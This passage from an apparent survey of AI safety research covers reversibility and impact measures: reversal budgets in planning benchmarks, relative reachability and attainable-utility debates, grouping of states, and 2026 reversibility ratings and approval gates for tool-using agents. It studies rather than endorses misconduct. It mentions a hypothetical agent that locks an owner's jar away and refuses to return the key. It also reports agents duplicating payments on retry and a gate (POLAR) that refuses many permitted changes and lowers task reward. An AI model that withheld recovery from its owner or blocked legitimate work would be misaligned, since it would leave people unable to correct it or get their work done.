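Canonaco and colleagues work out the first two rows, and the other two follow from the same rules. The best-case cost of undoing an order is 12, although an order that has not shipped costs only 3 to undo, because "best case" refers to luck during the return and the agent does not control whether the order ships.

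They suggest using these budgets to decide when an agent should ask a person for approval. The agent could act freely when an action's worst-case reversal cost is small, and would ask first if the action is irreversible, only weakly reversible, or has no acceptable limit on that cost. It could then add items to the cart on its own but would ask before ordering, which seems right. The last two rows show that the rule can also go wrong. With a limit of 12, the agent would need approval to remove an item from the cart, because adding it again might fail any number of times. It could search freely, but only because it could order whatever it found and send it back, which no customer would want.

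Putting every cost that has no upper limit in one category also hides large differences. Canonaco and colleagues leave out expected costs because their planning models contain no probabilities. Suppose a designer knows that each attempt to add the item fails with probability q. Each attempt requires a search and an add, so undoing a shipped order costs 10 + 2/(1 − q) on average, which is about 12.2 if q is 0.1 and 210 if q is 0.99. A limit that holds with 99% probability would also distinguish the two cases, at 14 and 928 respectively.

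Limiting the cost of undoing each action doesn't set a fixed limit on the cost of undoing a whole plan. If an agent takes n actions and can undo each one at a cost of at most k, it can undo them all in reverse order for at most nk. A hundred actions that each meet a limit of 12 could therefore cost up to 1,200 to undo. For an agent that carries out long plans, it would be safer to apply the limit to the whole sequence, which is the kind of problem that Eiter and colleagues posed in 2008.

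### The test on 1,871 actions

Canonaco and colleagues computed these budgets for 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning domains. They looked only for universal and uniform reversal, meaning a single policy that undoes the action no matter which state it was taken in.

Their program first checks whether the action changes only variables in its precondition. Of the 1,871 actions, 693 fail this check, so by Med and colleagues' result no single policy can guarantee their reversal. For the remaining 1,178, the program looks for the lowest-cost plan back from each outcome, as if the agent could choose how chance events turn out. If it finds one for every outcome, the action gets a weak certificate. The program then looks for policies that guarantee a return from each outcome at the lowest worst-case cost and tries to merge them. It tests actions without a weak certificate for irreversibility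 by ignoring every variable the action doesn't involve. If the agent can't make the precondition true again even in this simplified world, the action is irreversible.

| Result, with every action costing 1 | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Weak certificate | 900 |
| of these: guaranteed return with a cost limit | 383 |
| guaranteed return, but only by cyclic policies | 506 |
| no guaranteed return found | 10 |
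| policies found but not mergeable | 1 |
| Certified irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

More than half of the actions with weak certificates, 506 in total, have a guaranteed return without a cost limit, but 504 of them come from one air-travel domain, ZenoTravel. In the other 19 domains, 383 of the 396 weakly reversible actions have a return with a cost limit. The test therefore shows that the cyclic category does occur, but not how common it is.

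Med and colleagues had already classified the 504 ZenoTravel actions as strongly reversible. Both results are correct, because fairness guarantees the return but doesn't limit how many steps it takes. The ten actions with no guaranteed return come from two domains where Med and colleagues first reported strong reversals, then corrected them to weak ones in an erratum.

The benchmarks contain few long repairs. Among the 383 actions with a cost limit, the median worst-case cost is one action and the maximum is two. Outside ZenoTravel, the average best-case cost of a weak reversal is about 1.07. Two other cost models assign higher costs to actions that involve more variables or have more outcomes. Under these models, the cost limits rose but the classifications stayed the same.

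Only the 383 actions with a cost limit could pass the approval rule, so the agent would have to ask a person about the other 1,488, roughly four in five. Many of those requests would result from the limits of the search, which left 813 actions unclassified.

The search is limited to reverse policies whose actions involve only variables in the original action's precondition. This makes the computation much smaller, and any policy it finds also works in the full problem. But the search can miss good policies. In an example from Med and colleagues, an agent moves from A to B, and a separate variable determines whether it can go straight back or has to go through C. A policy that checks this variable always gets the agent back in at most two steps. The restricted search misses this policy because the variable isn't in the precondition for moving from A to B.

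For the same reason, the budgets it finds are only upper limits, since a return policy that uses other variables may need a smaller budget. A cyclic result doesn't rule out a policy with a cost limit in the full problem, and a failed merge doesn't rule out other policies that would merge. In the block-stacking domain, 185 of 190 actions remain unclassified. Chrpa and colleagues give moving blocks as a typical example of a reversible action in planning without chance events, so the test's restrictions may explain much of this result.

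Canonaco and colleagues also provide a quick test that can reject a proposed budget k without finding a return policy. Returning to the earlier state makes the original action possible again, so a full return costs at least as much as satisfying the action's precondition. If a lower bound on that cost is above k, no return within k exists. The test rejected a budget of 1 for 788 of the 1,178 eligible actions and a budget of 10 for 64 of them. If the test doesn't reject a budget, a return within that budget may or may not exist.

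### Who carries out the return

All of these definitions take a list of available actions as given, and the planning papers assume that the agent that took the original action will also reverse it. Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on who has to reverse it. An agent that has locked the jar in a cupboard can unlock the door and put the jar back on the shelf. If someone then switches the agent off and nobody finds the key, the owner has no reverse policy.

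The same calculation works for a person if the designer replaces the agent's actions with the person's. The person may not know the starting state, so she needs either one policy that works for every starting state or a record of how things were. She may also find a different state from the one the agent left, because real orders can ship overnight, whereas nothing changes in these planning models unless the agent acts. An order that costs 3 to undo today may cost 12 tomorrow, so a budget for human repair should start from the states people are likely to find when they notice the problem.

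Including other people's actions can also make the measure less useful. Xie and colleagues count an object on the floor as one the robot arm cannot recover, even though a supervisor can reset the environment. If they had included the supervisor's actions, almost nothing in their experiments would have counted as irreversible, and the agent could not have learned when to ask for help. A designer may therefore need two measurements, one of what the agent can undo alone and one of what people can undo without it.

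The fairness assumption can fail when undoing an action depends on an uncooperative agent. Suppose the agent that locked up the jar is still running and the owner can ask it for the key. If the model lists "hands it over" and "refuses" as possible outcomes, fairness implies that she will get the key if she keeps asking, so locking up the jar counts as strongly reversible for her. The assumption is plausible for a stiff lock, which opens or sticks by chance, but not for an agent that always refuses. Requiring a cost limit would expose the mistake, because no number of requests is certain to be enough. The designer should assume that an agent that may not cooperate will respond in the way that makes the return hardest.

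A reverse policy restores nothing unless the agent uses it. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 0 while the jar is on the table, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Requiring the agent to restore everything when it finishes would be worse, because that would encourage offsetting. A more useful requirement is that the agent can undo an action and does so when an authorized person asks. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety condition requires that the agent be able to get home if someone recalls it, but assumes that the agent obeys. Designers can test obedience separately by asking the agent to undo some of its actions and recording how often it succeeds and how much time and other resources it uses.

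### Regaining value instead of returning to a state

A person affected by an action may not need the exact earlier state back if she can still achieve what she wants. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define recoverability in terms of attainable value. They compare an agent that has behaved optimally up to time t with one that has followed some other policy, however bad, and assume both behave optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference in their expected future value shrinks to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment with suitable discounting, a learner that eventually behaves almost optimally doesn't keep losing value because of its early mistakes.

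Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step the jar is on the shelf, with g = 0.9 and values scaled to a maximum of 1. The best attainable value is then 1 from the shelf, 0.9 from the table and 0 once the jar is broken. A bad policy can break the jar, so the difference can be 1 at any later time and the environment is not recoverable. Without the "drop" action, a bad policy can still leave the jar on the table at any time, which makes the difference 0.1. That difference never shrinks, so the environment fails the condition even though the agent can always put the jar back. It would pass if the agent's planning horizon grew over time, because one lost step would matter less and less.

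If the reward doesn't depend on the jar, the environment is recoverable even when the agent can break the jar. Recoverability therefore depends on the reward, unlike the ability to return to a state.

The two ideas are connected by an inequality. For any reward that is never negative,

V(x) ≥ R(x;s) · V(s),

where V is the best attainable value. From x, one option is to return to s by the best route and then pursue the goal from there, which is worth at least R(x;s) · V(s). The jar on the table is a case in which the two sides are equal, at 0.9. One value of R therefore limits the loss for every such goal at once. With g = 0.99, a certain return in twelve steps preserves at least 88% of the attainable value for any such goal, without anyone having to know what the goals are.

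The inequality applies only if V and R describe the same person or agent, so the agent's ability to return doesn't protect the owner's goals.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2022) protects other people's goals by adding their prospects to the agent's reward. At the end of its task, the agent receives an additional reward based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. The designer supplies a probability distribution over their possible value functions. Suppose the agent's own task involves neither the jar nor any paper:

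| What the agent does | Can the agent return to the earlier state? | Its own attainable value | The owner's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a jar the owner uses | no | unchanged | worse |
| Locks the jar away and keeps the key | yes | unchanged | worse |
| Burns an envelope nobody needs | no | unchanged | unchanged |
| Moves the jar to where the owner wants it | yes | unchanged | better |

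Only the last column matches what the owner would say about all four actions, but it requires a good estimate of what she wants. The last row also shows that the added reward can encourage the agent to rearrange other people's things when it predicts that this will benefit them. A designer who only wants to prevent harm could stop increasing the reward once the owner's prospects are as good as they were before the agent acted.

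If nobody has a good estimate of the owner's goals, it is safer to require that she can restore the earlier state herself, quickly and with near certainty. By the inequality, this protects every goal she might have, including those the designer never thought of. The drawback is that the agent would also have to ask before burning the envelope.

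## When a restored state counts as the same state

An owner can restore an earlier state only if it is clear which states count as the earlier one. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket stands at the edge, and its water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in on the way.

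Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people want from the bucket. If they want roughly that much water, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If someone had balanced the salts for an industrial process, the robot also has to correct the mixture, which is much harder. If the water came from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, no other water will do. Suppose dipping the bucket takes three steps and restoring the salts takes fifty. The best-policy reachability of the earlier state is then:

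| What has to be the same | Undiscounted | With g = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough quantity of water | 1 | 0.97 |
| Balance of salts | 1 | 0.61 |
| The exact molecules | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong concludes that, strictly speaking, almost every action is irreversible. People call many actions reversible because they can return to a state so similar to the original that nobody cares about the difference.

The robot can't solve the problem by always avoiding the bucket. Almost any action could do great and permanent harm according to some utility function, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing. It should kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and crossing quickly is valuable. Armstrong points out that both conditions are human value judgments.

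### Krakovna's and Turner's replies

Krakovna replied in the comments that a designer can supply these judgments in two ways. The designer can set the weight of the penalty relative to the task reward, based on how much the contents matter compared with the goal. If the robot is running to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, a low weight lets it kick the bucket. The designer can also weight individual states or auxiliary rewards by how much the contents matter in themselves. The designer might not have to ask anyone for these weights, because the way people have arranged their surroundings reveals some of their preferences.

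Armstrong agreed, claiming that a low-impact agent needs some but not all information about human preferences, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

Turner rejected the framing, writing that AUP, the attainable utility penalty, "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". When the agent can't observe the whole state, the auxiliary goals concern what it senses, so in his view nobody has to decide whether molecules count. He expected a reasonably farsighted agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change the agent's prospects for most goals, and he saw no real risk in that caution. Armstrong answered that the robot will sometimes have to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket.

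Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point that a measure without information about human preferences could penalize kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one equally. Turner found her summary cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what the measure needs to do. He wanted to stop an agent from taking so much power that people could no longer get it to do what they want.

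A measure with Turner's purpose can ignore the loss of the bath water, because that loss would not prevent anyone from redirecting the robot. A measure meant to protect vases has to count it, because the harm, as with a vase, is the loss of a particular thing that someone values.

### States that record everything

If the state includes the position of every molecule, the agent can't even undo carrying the jar to the table, because putting it back leaves the air in the room slightly different. A state with far less detail has the same problem if it includes a log of every action the agent has taken. After "carry" and "put back", the jar is on the shelf again, but the log has two new entries, and no action deletes an entry.

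The log turns the state graph into a tree. Each state has three successors, one for each action, and only one predecessor, the state before the latest log entry. After t steps there are 3^t possible states. The agent can never return to a state it has left, so best-policy reachability from any later state to any earlier one is 0.

Relative reachability then stops distinguishing harmless actions from destructive ones. Suppose the agent has ten steps and the baseline is the state after "stay". If the agent carries the jar instead, it can no longer reach any state whose log begins with "stay", which is about a third of the states in the tree. If it drops the jar, it loses the same states, so the penalty is about 1/3 in both cases. Without the log, the penalty was 0 for carrying the jar and 2/3 for dropping it.

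POWER, the average ability to achieve goals from a state, also becomes uninformative if every state in the tree has an independent random reward. For a very short-sighted agent, POWER is the average of the best reward one step ahead. With the jar on the shelf, three actions lead to three states, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. With the jar broken, all three actions leave it broken but add different entries to the log, so they still lead to three states and the average is again 3/4. Without the log, POWER with the jar broken was 1/2. For a more farsighted agent, POWER has a different value but is still the same in every state, because the same kind of tree grows from each one. This requires every state to offer the same number of actions.

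A critic of Turner's theorems about power objected that adding a log changes nothing the agent can do to the jar, so it seems strange that it should change the agent's power. The critic also argued that the real world may already contain such a log, for example in a security camera's recording. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, someone who knew the exact present state could work out most of the agent's past actions.

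Turner accepted that POWER would be equal everywhere in the tree, but replied that giving each logged state an independent reward produces a strange set of goals. Nearly all of them depend on the exact list of past actions, and a designer can easily write one to reward any sequence of actions. The goals people might give an agent are much more structured. If the rewards depend only on the jar, as they did originally, POWER is again 3/4 for the intact jar and 1/2 for the broken one, with or without the log. He added that a camera differs from the log because a destroyed agent can't affect the recording. The critic thought a preference for simple goals would have a similar effect to Turner's restriction, since few simple goals depend on a long history.

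How serious the problem is depends on how many goals concern the log. Suppose a goal has probability p of concerning only the jar and otherwise concerns only the log. Dropping the jar then lowers POWER by p/4, which is 0.25 if all goals concern the jar and 0.0025 if one in a hundred does. Turner's reply therefore works, but only because someone has decided that the jar matters and the log does not.

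### Groups of states

Instead of restricting the goals, a designer can group several states and count a return to any of them as a return to the earlier state. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that relative reachability can use sets of states in this way. The reachability of a group is the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching any of its members.

Enlarging a group of states that count as the same can't lower its reachability, because any policy that reaches the smaller group also reaches the larger one. So if an agent can't undo an action under a loose standard of sameness, it can't undo it under any stricter version of that standard either. Anyone who calls an action reversible should therefore state which differences they are ignoring.

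Suppose that after breaking the jar, the agent can fetch a new one of the same make from a shop and put it on the shelf in one step. If the state records which jar it is, there are five states: the original on the shelf or the table, a new jar on the shelf or the table, and no intact jar. The agent can reach all five before the drop but only three afterwards, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 2/5. If the original and the new jar count as the same, there are three groups of states. The agent can still reach all three after the drop, so the undiscounted penalty is 0. With g = 0.9, the penalty for this grouping is about 0.06, roughly twice the penalty for carrying the jar to the table.

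Weights on individual states can't replace this grouping. If the owner will accept any jar of that make, breaking the original should have a low penalty when the shop is open and a high penalty when it has closed for good. With five separate states and no discounting, the penalty is the combined weight of the two states that contain the original, whether or not the shop is open, so no choice of weights can produce both results. Grouping the two jars together gives a penalty of 0 with the shop open and 2/3 with it closed.

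### Grouping by perception

The simplest approach is to treat states as the same if they look the same to the agent. If the agent's camera can't see any difference between the original jar and its replacement, the replacement restores the earlier state. This approach ignores details the camera can't see, such as the positions of air molecules, so nobody has to list what is irrelevant.

However, the result depends on the agent's sensors. If an engineer adds a salt sensor to Armstrong's robot, kicking the bucket becomes much harder to undo, although neither the bucket nor anyone's interest in it has changed. Limited perception can also hide serious harm. If the agent can't detect an odorless poisonous gas, a room full of it belongs to the same group as a safe room.

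### Grouping by features people care about

A designer can instead choose a list of features and ignore everything else. *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, describes Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to use billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list should be detailed enough that a high-impact agent would change some of the answers, but coarse enough that a low-impact one would not. In one version, the difference between the current state x and the baseline b is

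d(x; b) = E[max over i of |f_i(x) − f_i(b)|],

where f_i is the value of feature i. If the list contains "number of intact jars in the house", the new jar restores the earlier value. If it also asks whether the owner's original jar is intact, the new jar doesn't.

Taking the largest change has the same flaw as unreachability, though, because the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Adding up the changes would avoid this, but the designer would have to decide how much each feature counts.

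Tracking large objects and ignoring small ones does not spare a designer from choosing features, because size is a poor guide to what people care about. The review gives the example of an AI system that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if effects were measured by the mass displaced.

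Krakovna and colleagues describe two methods that get some of the information about features from people. In one, the agent may change certain features freely and asks a supervisor before changing others. The other infers which features matter from the starting state, on the assumption that people have already arranged it to suit them. Because the second method uses the starting state as its baseline, they expect it to encourage interference. They also consider both methods too dependent on the available features to be general solutions.

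### Grouping by later results

Two states can also count as the same if the same later actions have the same results in both. Computer scientists call this bisimulation. To group states this way, a designer starts with a question about the state and separates the states for which the answer differs. If the same action leads from two states in one group to different groups, or to the same groups with different probabilities, she separates those two states as well. She repeats this until no group needs splitting.

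In the three-state jar example, we can treat "carry" and "put back" as a single action, "move". If the question is whether the jar is intact, the shelf and table states start in one group and the broken state in another. Moving an intact jar keeps it intact and dropping it breaks it, whether it starts on the shelf or the table, so neither group needs to be split. Carrying the jar to the table then doesn't change its group, and there is nothing to undo. If the question is whether the jar is on the shelf, the table and broken states start in the same group. But "move" puts a jar from the table on the shelf and leaves a broken one where it is, so that group splits, giving the original three states. Under either question, an identical new jar belongs in the same group as the old one.

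The method needs an initial question. Without one, all the states start in a single group. Every action leads back into that group, so the group never splits, and even smashing the jar counts as no change.

Donald Hobson proposed a related standard in the discussion of the bucket. He imagined that someone would later tip the water either into a pool or into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. The same change to the water matters only in the second case, because of what happens afterwards. He hoped to define this without human judgment by comparing quantities that remain useful for predicting the future, such as total energy, and ignoring those that quickly stop being useful, such as the exact position of a single atom. He called the idea a rough sketch and said he wouldn't be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

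Armstrong replied that what people count as the same varies too much for this. Someone who needs any liquid at all would accept purple-tinted alcohol as a replacement, but the widow would accept no replacement for her husband's bath water. Hobson's standard works well for the reactor, where the harm is a physical consequence. It fails for the bath water if the widow never finds out about the replacement. Everything then happens as it would have with the original water, so the standard would count the water as restored, although she would surely disagree.

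The table shows how the choice affects the jar. In both cases, a jar ends up on the shelf:

| What has to be the same | Carry the jar to the table and put it back | Drop the jar and fetch an identical one |
|---|---|---|
| Every molecule, or the log of actions | not restored | not restored |
| Which jar it is and where it stands | restored | not restored |
| What the agent's camera shows | restored | restored |
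| Number of intact jars in the house | restored | restored |
| Results of later actions, starting from "Is a jar on the shelf?" | restored | restored |

The groups may also need to change when people acquire new abilities. Turner later argued, writing as TurnTrout (2019) in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, that people judge an event's impact by how it affects their ability to get what they want, rather than by how much the world changes. In a comment, Kaj Sotala suggested that human concepts group states by their usefulness. Money fifty steps away is "within reach" whichever direction it is in. Money on the Moon and money in another star system are both out of reach, so moving it from one to the other has little impact.

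Sotala's historical example is the American rule that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. Aircraft made that space useful to other people, and Congress declared the airways public. Similarly, a designer who groups together all the states in which the money is out of reach would have to split that group once someone could travel to the Moon.

### Whether a measure can ignore human values

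Michael Cohen argued in the bucket discussion that AUP might rank many cases correctly without any information about preferences. For most goals, the particular molecules don't matter, so losing the contents of the bucket sets the agent back by roughly the effort of replacing them. With the step counts assumed earlier and g = 0.99, a goal that needs the contents loses up to 3% of its attainable value if the agent can refill the bucket and up to 39% if it has to restore the salts. AUP therefore correctly assigns a higher penalty to losing the industrial mixture.

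Cohen's argument doesn't extend to the bath water. Only goals about those particular molecules are permanently set back, so the penalty for the loss the widow minds most would be low if the set contained few such goals, and if it contained many, the penalty for kicking an ordinary bucket would be high too. The designer can correct this only by including goals about the bath water's molecules and leaving out goals about those of ordinary water, which requires knowing about the widow.

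By 2021, Krakovna had reached a similar conclusion. She said on AXRP that it was "probably not possible" for an impact measure to be both useful and independent of human values, and credited Rohin Shah with the point. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she accepted that the measure has to include preferences in how it describes states, how it weights different options, or both.

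A commenter on TurnTrout's post asked why a designer who has to learn people's preferences anyway should use a separate measure. Matthew Barnett replied that an agent optimizing a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, while a penalty based on slightly wrong auxiliary goals may still protect most of what people want. The success of random auxiliary rewards in small gridworlds gives his argument some support, but those gridworlds contained only a few objects, and their designers had already left out details such as molecules. Krakovna tentatively added that keeping the penalty separate from the task reward could make it easier for people to see what the agent has learned about their preferences.

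### When preferences change

What counts as an adequate replacement can change over time. On the day of the husband's bath, any water would have been adequate. In an MIT master's thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, Mayer (2024) studies how often a robot acts irreversibly when the person it is helping changes her mind. They act in a small grid with two or four locations, and her goal moves between them over time. In this setup, an irreversible action removes a transition between states, so nobody has to decide which states count as the same.

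One reason for the study was that a robot might be more reluctant to take irreversible actions if it expects preferences to change. Instead, when the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions the more often the goal moved. It rarely took any when the person acted optimally.

A calculation with the jar suggests one way this could happen. Suppose the owner wants the jar either on the shelf or on the table, and at each step she switches her preference with probability q. The agent can keep moving the jar to the place she last wanted it, or glue it down where it is, which removes the transitions between shelf and table. She may switch again before the agent's move takes effect. If the jar starts in the right place and g = 0.9, the discounted share of later steps on which it is where she wants it is:

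| Chance of a switch per step | Agent keeps moving the jar | Agent glues it down | Loss from gluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Gluing the jar down does little harm if she rarely changes her mind, because the jar is already in the right place. It also does little harm if she changes her mind too often for the agent to keep up. Being able to move the jar matters most between these extremes, so if gluing has some small advantage, such as protecting the jar from being knocked over, more frequent changes of mind can make the agent more willing to glue it. This may not be the reason for Mayer's result, and it doesn't explain why the robot behaved differently with an optimal person.

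Counting irreversible actions also gives every removed transition the same weight, whether or not the person would have used it. In the jar example, whether the agent keeps her options open depends on its estimate of q. If she switches one time in ten and the agent believes she switches four times in ten, it will underestimate the loss from gluing by about two thirds.

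## Reversibility ratings for tool-using agents

A language-model agent that calls software tools can change files, databases, bookings and other people's inboxes. Nobody can list the states it might reach or the probabilities of moving between them, so a designer can't compute reachability or any of the averages. Several research groups in 2026 instead rate each action by whether someone knows a way to recover from it. People write these ratings by hand, with no calculation over policies, whereas an agent learns precedence from recorded behavior.

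As with a trained reset policy, a known recovery procedure can show that an action is reversible. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the action is irreversible, because an undocumented procedure may exist.

### The classes R0 to R4

*Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls into five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | reading rows from a database | act freely |
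| R1, restorable | writing back a saved earlier state | committing a change in Git, a version-control program | act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | a further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable result | creating a database table | ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | ask each time |
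| R4, irreversible | no recovery exists | sending a message to outsiders | never act alone |

A call is rated R1 when someone has saved the complete earlier state, whoever is responsible for the call can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

Each tool's entry is a declared recovery contract. It gives the tool's class and the reason for it, and can add rules for particular arguments, a compensating action, a time limit for undoing, and a note that the action discloses information. An operator can claim R1 for some riskier actions by saving the earlier state first. The contract must then specify what to save, how to restore it, and how long to keep the copy. If the software can't confirm the copy before the call, the original class applies.

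The classifier applies fixed rules and uses no language model. It starts with the class for the tool's broadest effect, then checks for a rule that matches the call's arguments. For example, a call that only previews a file edit changes nothing, so a rule can lower it to R0. A tool without an entry normally gets R4. An approval gate then holds any call rated R2 to R4 until a person approves it. The agent's existing permissions govern R0 and R1 calls.

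The registry covers 536 tools, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These ratings are drafts, and one of the paper's two authors reviewed 150 of them with suggestions from an AI system. Of the reviewer's 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. The reviewer moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to R2 or above. Since R1 is the highest class that the gate allows without approval, the reviewer's ratings would require approval for nearly every action classed as restorable in the registry. The reviewer approved most of the suggestions in batches, so this isn't an independent check, but it shows how much a tool's class depends on assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it.

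Many tools already have simpler labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as affecting outside systems. *Can You Undo It?* translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools whose hints could be verified. The classes matched the registry's for 363 tools and differed for 118, including all 13 R2 tools in the comparison, because the hints cannot express compensation. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the gate would require confirmation. Using the hints instead of the registry would remove the confirmation step for 20 tools and add it for 41. Because the registry's ratings are drafts, these figures measure disagreement between the two sources, not error in either.

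### When the recorded undo fails

The paper also tested some of the declared recoveries by carrying out an action and then undoing it:

| Action and undo | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit a file, then restore the saved copy | exact, but a colleague's later edits disappeared |
| Commit in Git, then reset | exact for ordinary commits; after a merge, Git lost its record that the merge was pending |
| The same, after a colleague's later commit | removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's |
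| Create a table, then delete it | exact for a plain table; one with automatic numbering left an extra internal table behind |
| The same, after a colleague added a row | the row disappeared |
| Update a row, then issue a rollback command | no effect, because the database had already made the change final |
| Close a browser tab, then reopen it | unsaved plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari; unsaved rich text came back in none of them |

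Within each scenario, the result was the same for every test text. The researchers chose the scenarios to test particular claims, so the table can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in general.

After the agent deleted the table with the colleague's row in it, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. Best-policy reachability would count this as a perfect return, but the starting state is the wrong target when other people are working too. For the edited file, a better target is the inaction baseline, the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it. A three-way merge tries to produce this by comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removing only the agent's change. It preserved the colleague's work in all four test files when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, it left the file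 unchanged for a person to resolve. The table is harder because, without the agent, the colleague would have had no table to add a row to. Neither the starting state nor the inaction baseline includes the row, so the safest procedure is to check for later changes and refuse to delete the table if there are any.

The classes also assume that every call works as requested. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a call succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, for example when a payment goes through just before the connection drops. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when there was no fault, but recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the trials where they could do the task. Commercial models showed a similar gap. Agents that retried the call, unable to tell whether it had already gone through, duplicated its effect in 53.3% of trials.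 Attaching a unique key to each request lets a server ignore repeats, and recovery was 100% in the three workflows where the server supported such keys. Whether an agent can recover from a payment therefore depends only partly on whether a refund tool exists.

### Compensation, and what planning can change

*Revisable by Design* (April 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after an email, can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, leave no practical way to compensate.

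The paper is about users who change their request while the agent is working. Its algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for what it can from that point on, and continues from there. With DeepSeek-V3, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, while starting over scored 3.17 but discarded 11.41.

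According to the theory behind the algorithm, once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, it can't avoid the cost of compensation, and after a conflicting irreversible action it can't fully satisfy the request. *Revisable by Design* concludes that reducing these costs requires different tools or workflows, rather than a better planner or model.

The claim is true of actions the agent has already taken, where it follows almost directly from the definitions, but false of the costs an agent should expect before it starts. Suppose a task has ten steps, one of which is sending invitations, and correcting them would cost 5. The user changes her mind once, with equal probability after any of the ten steps. If the agent sends the invitations at step 3, the probability that they have already gone out when she changes her mind is 8/10, so the expected cost is 4.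 If it uses the same tools but sends the invitations last, the expected cost is 0.5.

The paper's remedies include "restructuring workflows to defer irreversible steps", which a planner can often do by itself. Its timing experiment also supports deferring them. In simulated runs, the algorithm discarded no actions when the new request arrived before any compensable or irreversible action, and an average of 2.10 actions when the request arrived after all of them.

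The paper also claims that an agent should expect at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs in n steps, where ρ is the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. But an agent may use those tools for more than that share of its steps. In the paper's case study, ρ is 0.25, so nine steps should include nearly seven actions with unavoidable costs, but the agent took eight harmless steps before its first compensable one.

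A planner can also replace a risky action with a milder one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes fixing a safe default for each risky action in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Such safeguards help some models more than others. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) tested a set of safety checks for agents that write to public ledgers, using 60 adversarial cases. The checks raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points for two models that wrote aggressively, but by only about 3 for a cautious one, probably because it was already avoiding most of the bad writes.

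Postponing also has drawbacks, since the venue may fill up while the agent waits, and other steps may depend on the booking. In the invitation example, waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss from the delay is below 3.5.

### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person declares one or more of five relations:

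| Declared relation | Score |
|---|---|
| another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| the action is reversible while some condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
| another tool compensates for the action at a loss | w · (1 − loss) |
| the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| the action has an outside effect, such as an outgoing message | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry. Before each call that would change something, the program searches the entries for a sequence of tools that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses the call if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80. With w = 0.9, a 5% loss gives a score of 0.855, which passes, and a 20% loss gives 0.72, which fails.

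The score is not a probability of return, because w expresses confidence in an entry and the program never tries the undo, even in simulation. Using the weakest step's score for the whole sequence also ignores how risks add up. Ten steps that score 0.9 individually also score 0.9 as a sequence. If each step had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten would work only about 35% of the time.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. With POLAR, average task reward, also on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that did best without POLAR. On retail tasks it fell for five of the six models, by up to 0.24. In comparisons of the same tasks with and without POLAR, the 95% interval for the change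 in reward was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in four others.

One of their control experiments raises doubts about the gains. The airline has no tools that exactly reverse each other, so when the researchers allowed only exact inverses, the program refused almost every change. With Qwen3-8B, this restriction raised reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that searching for a way to undo a change works better than stopping a weak model from making changes. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

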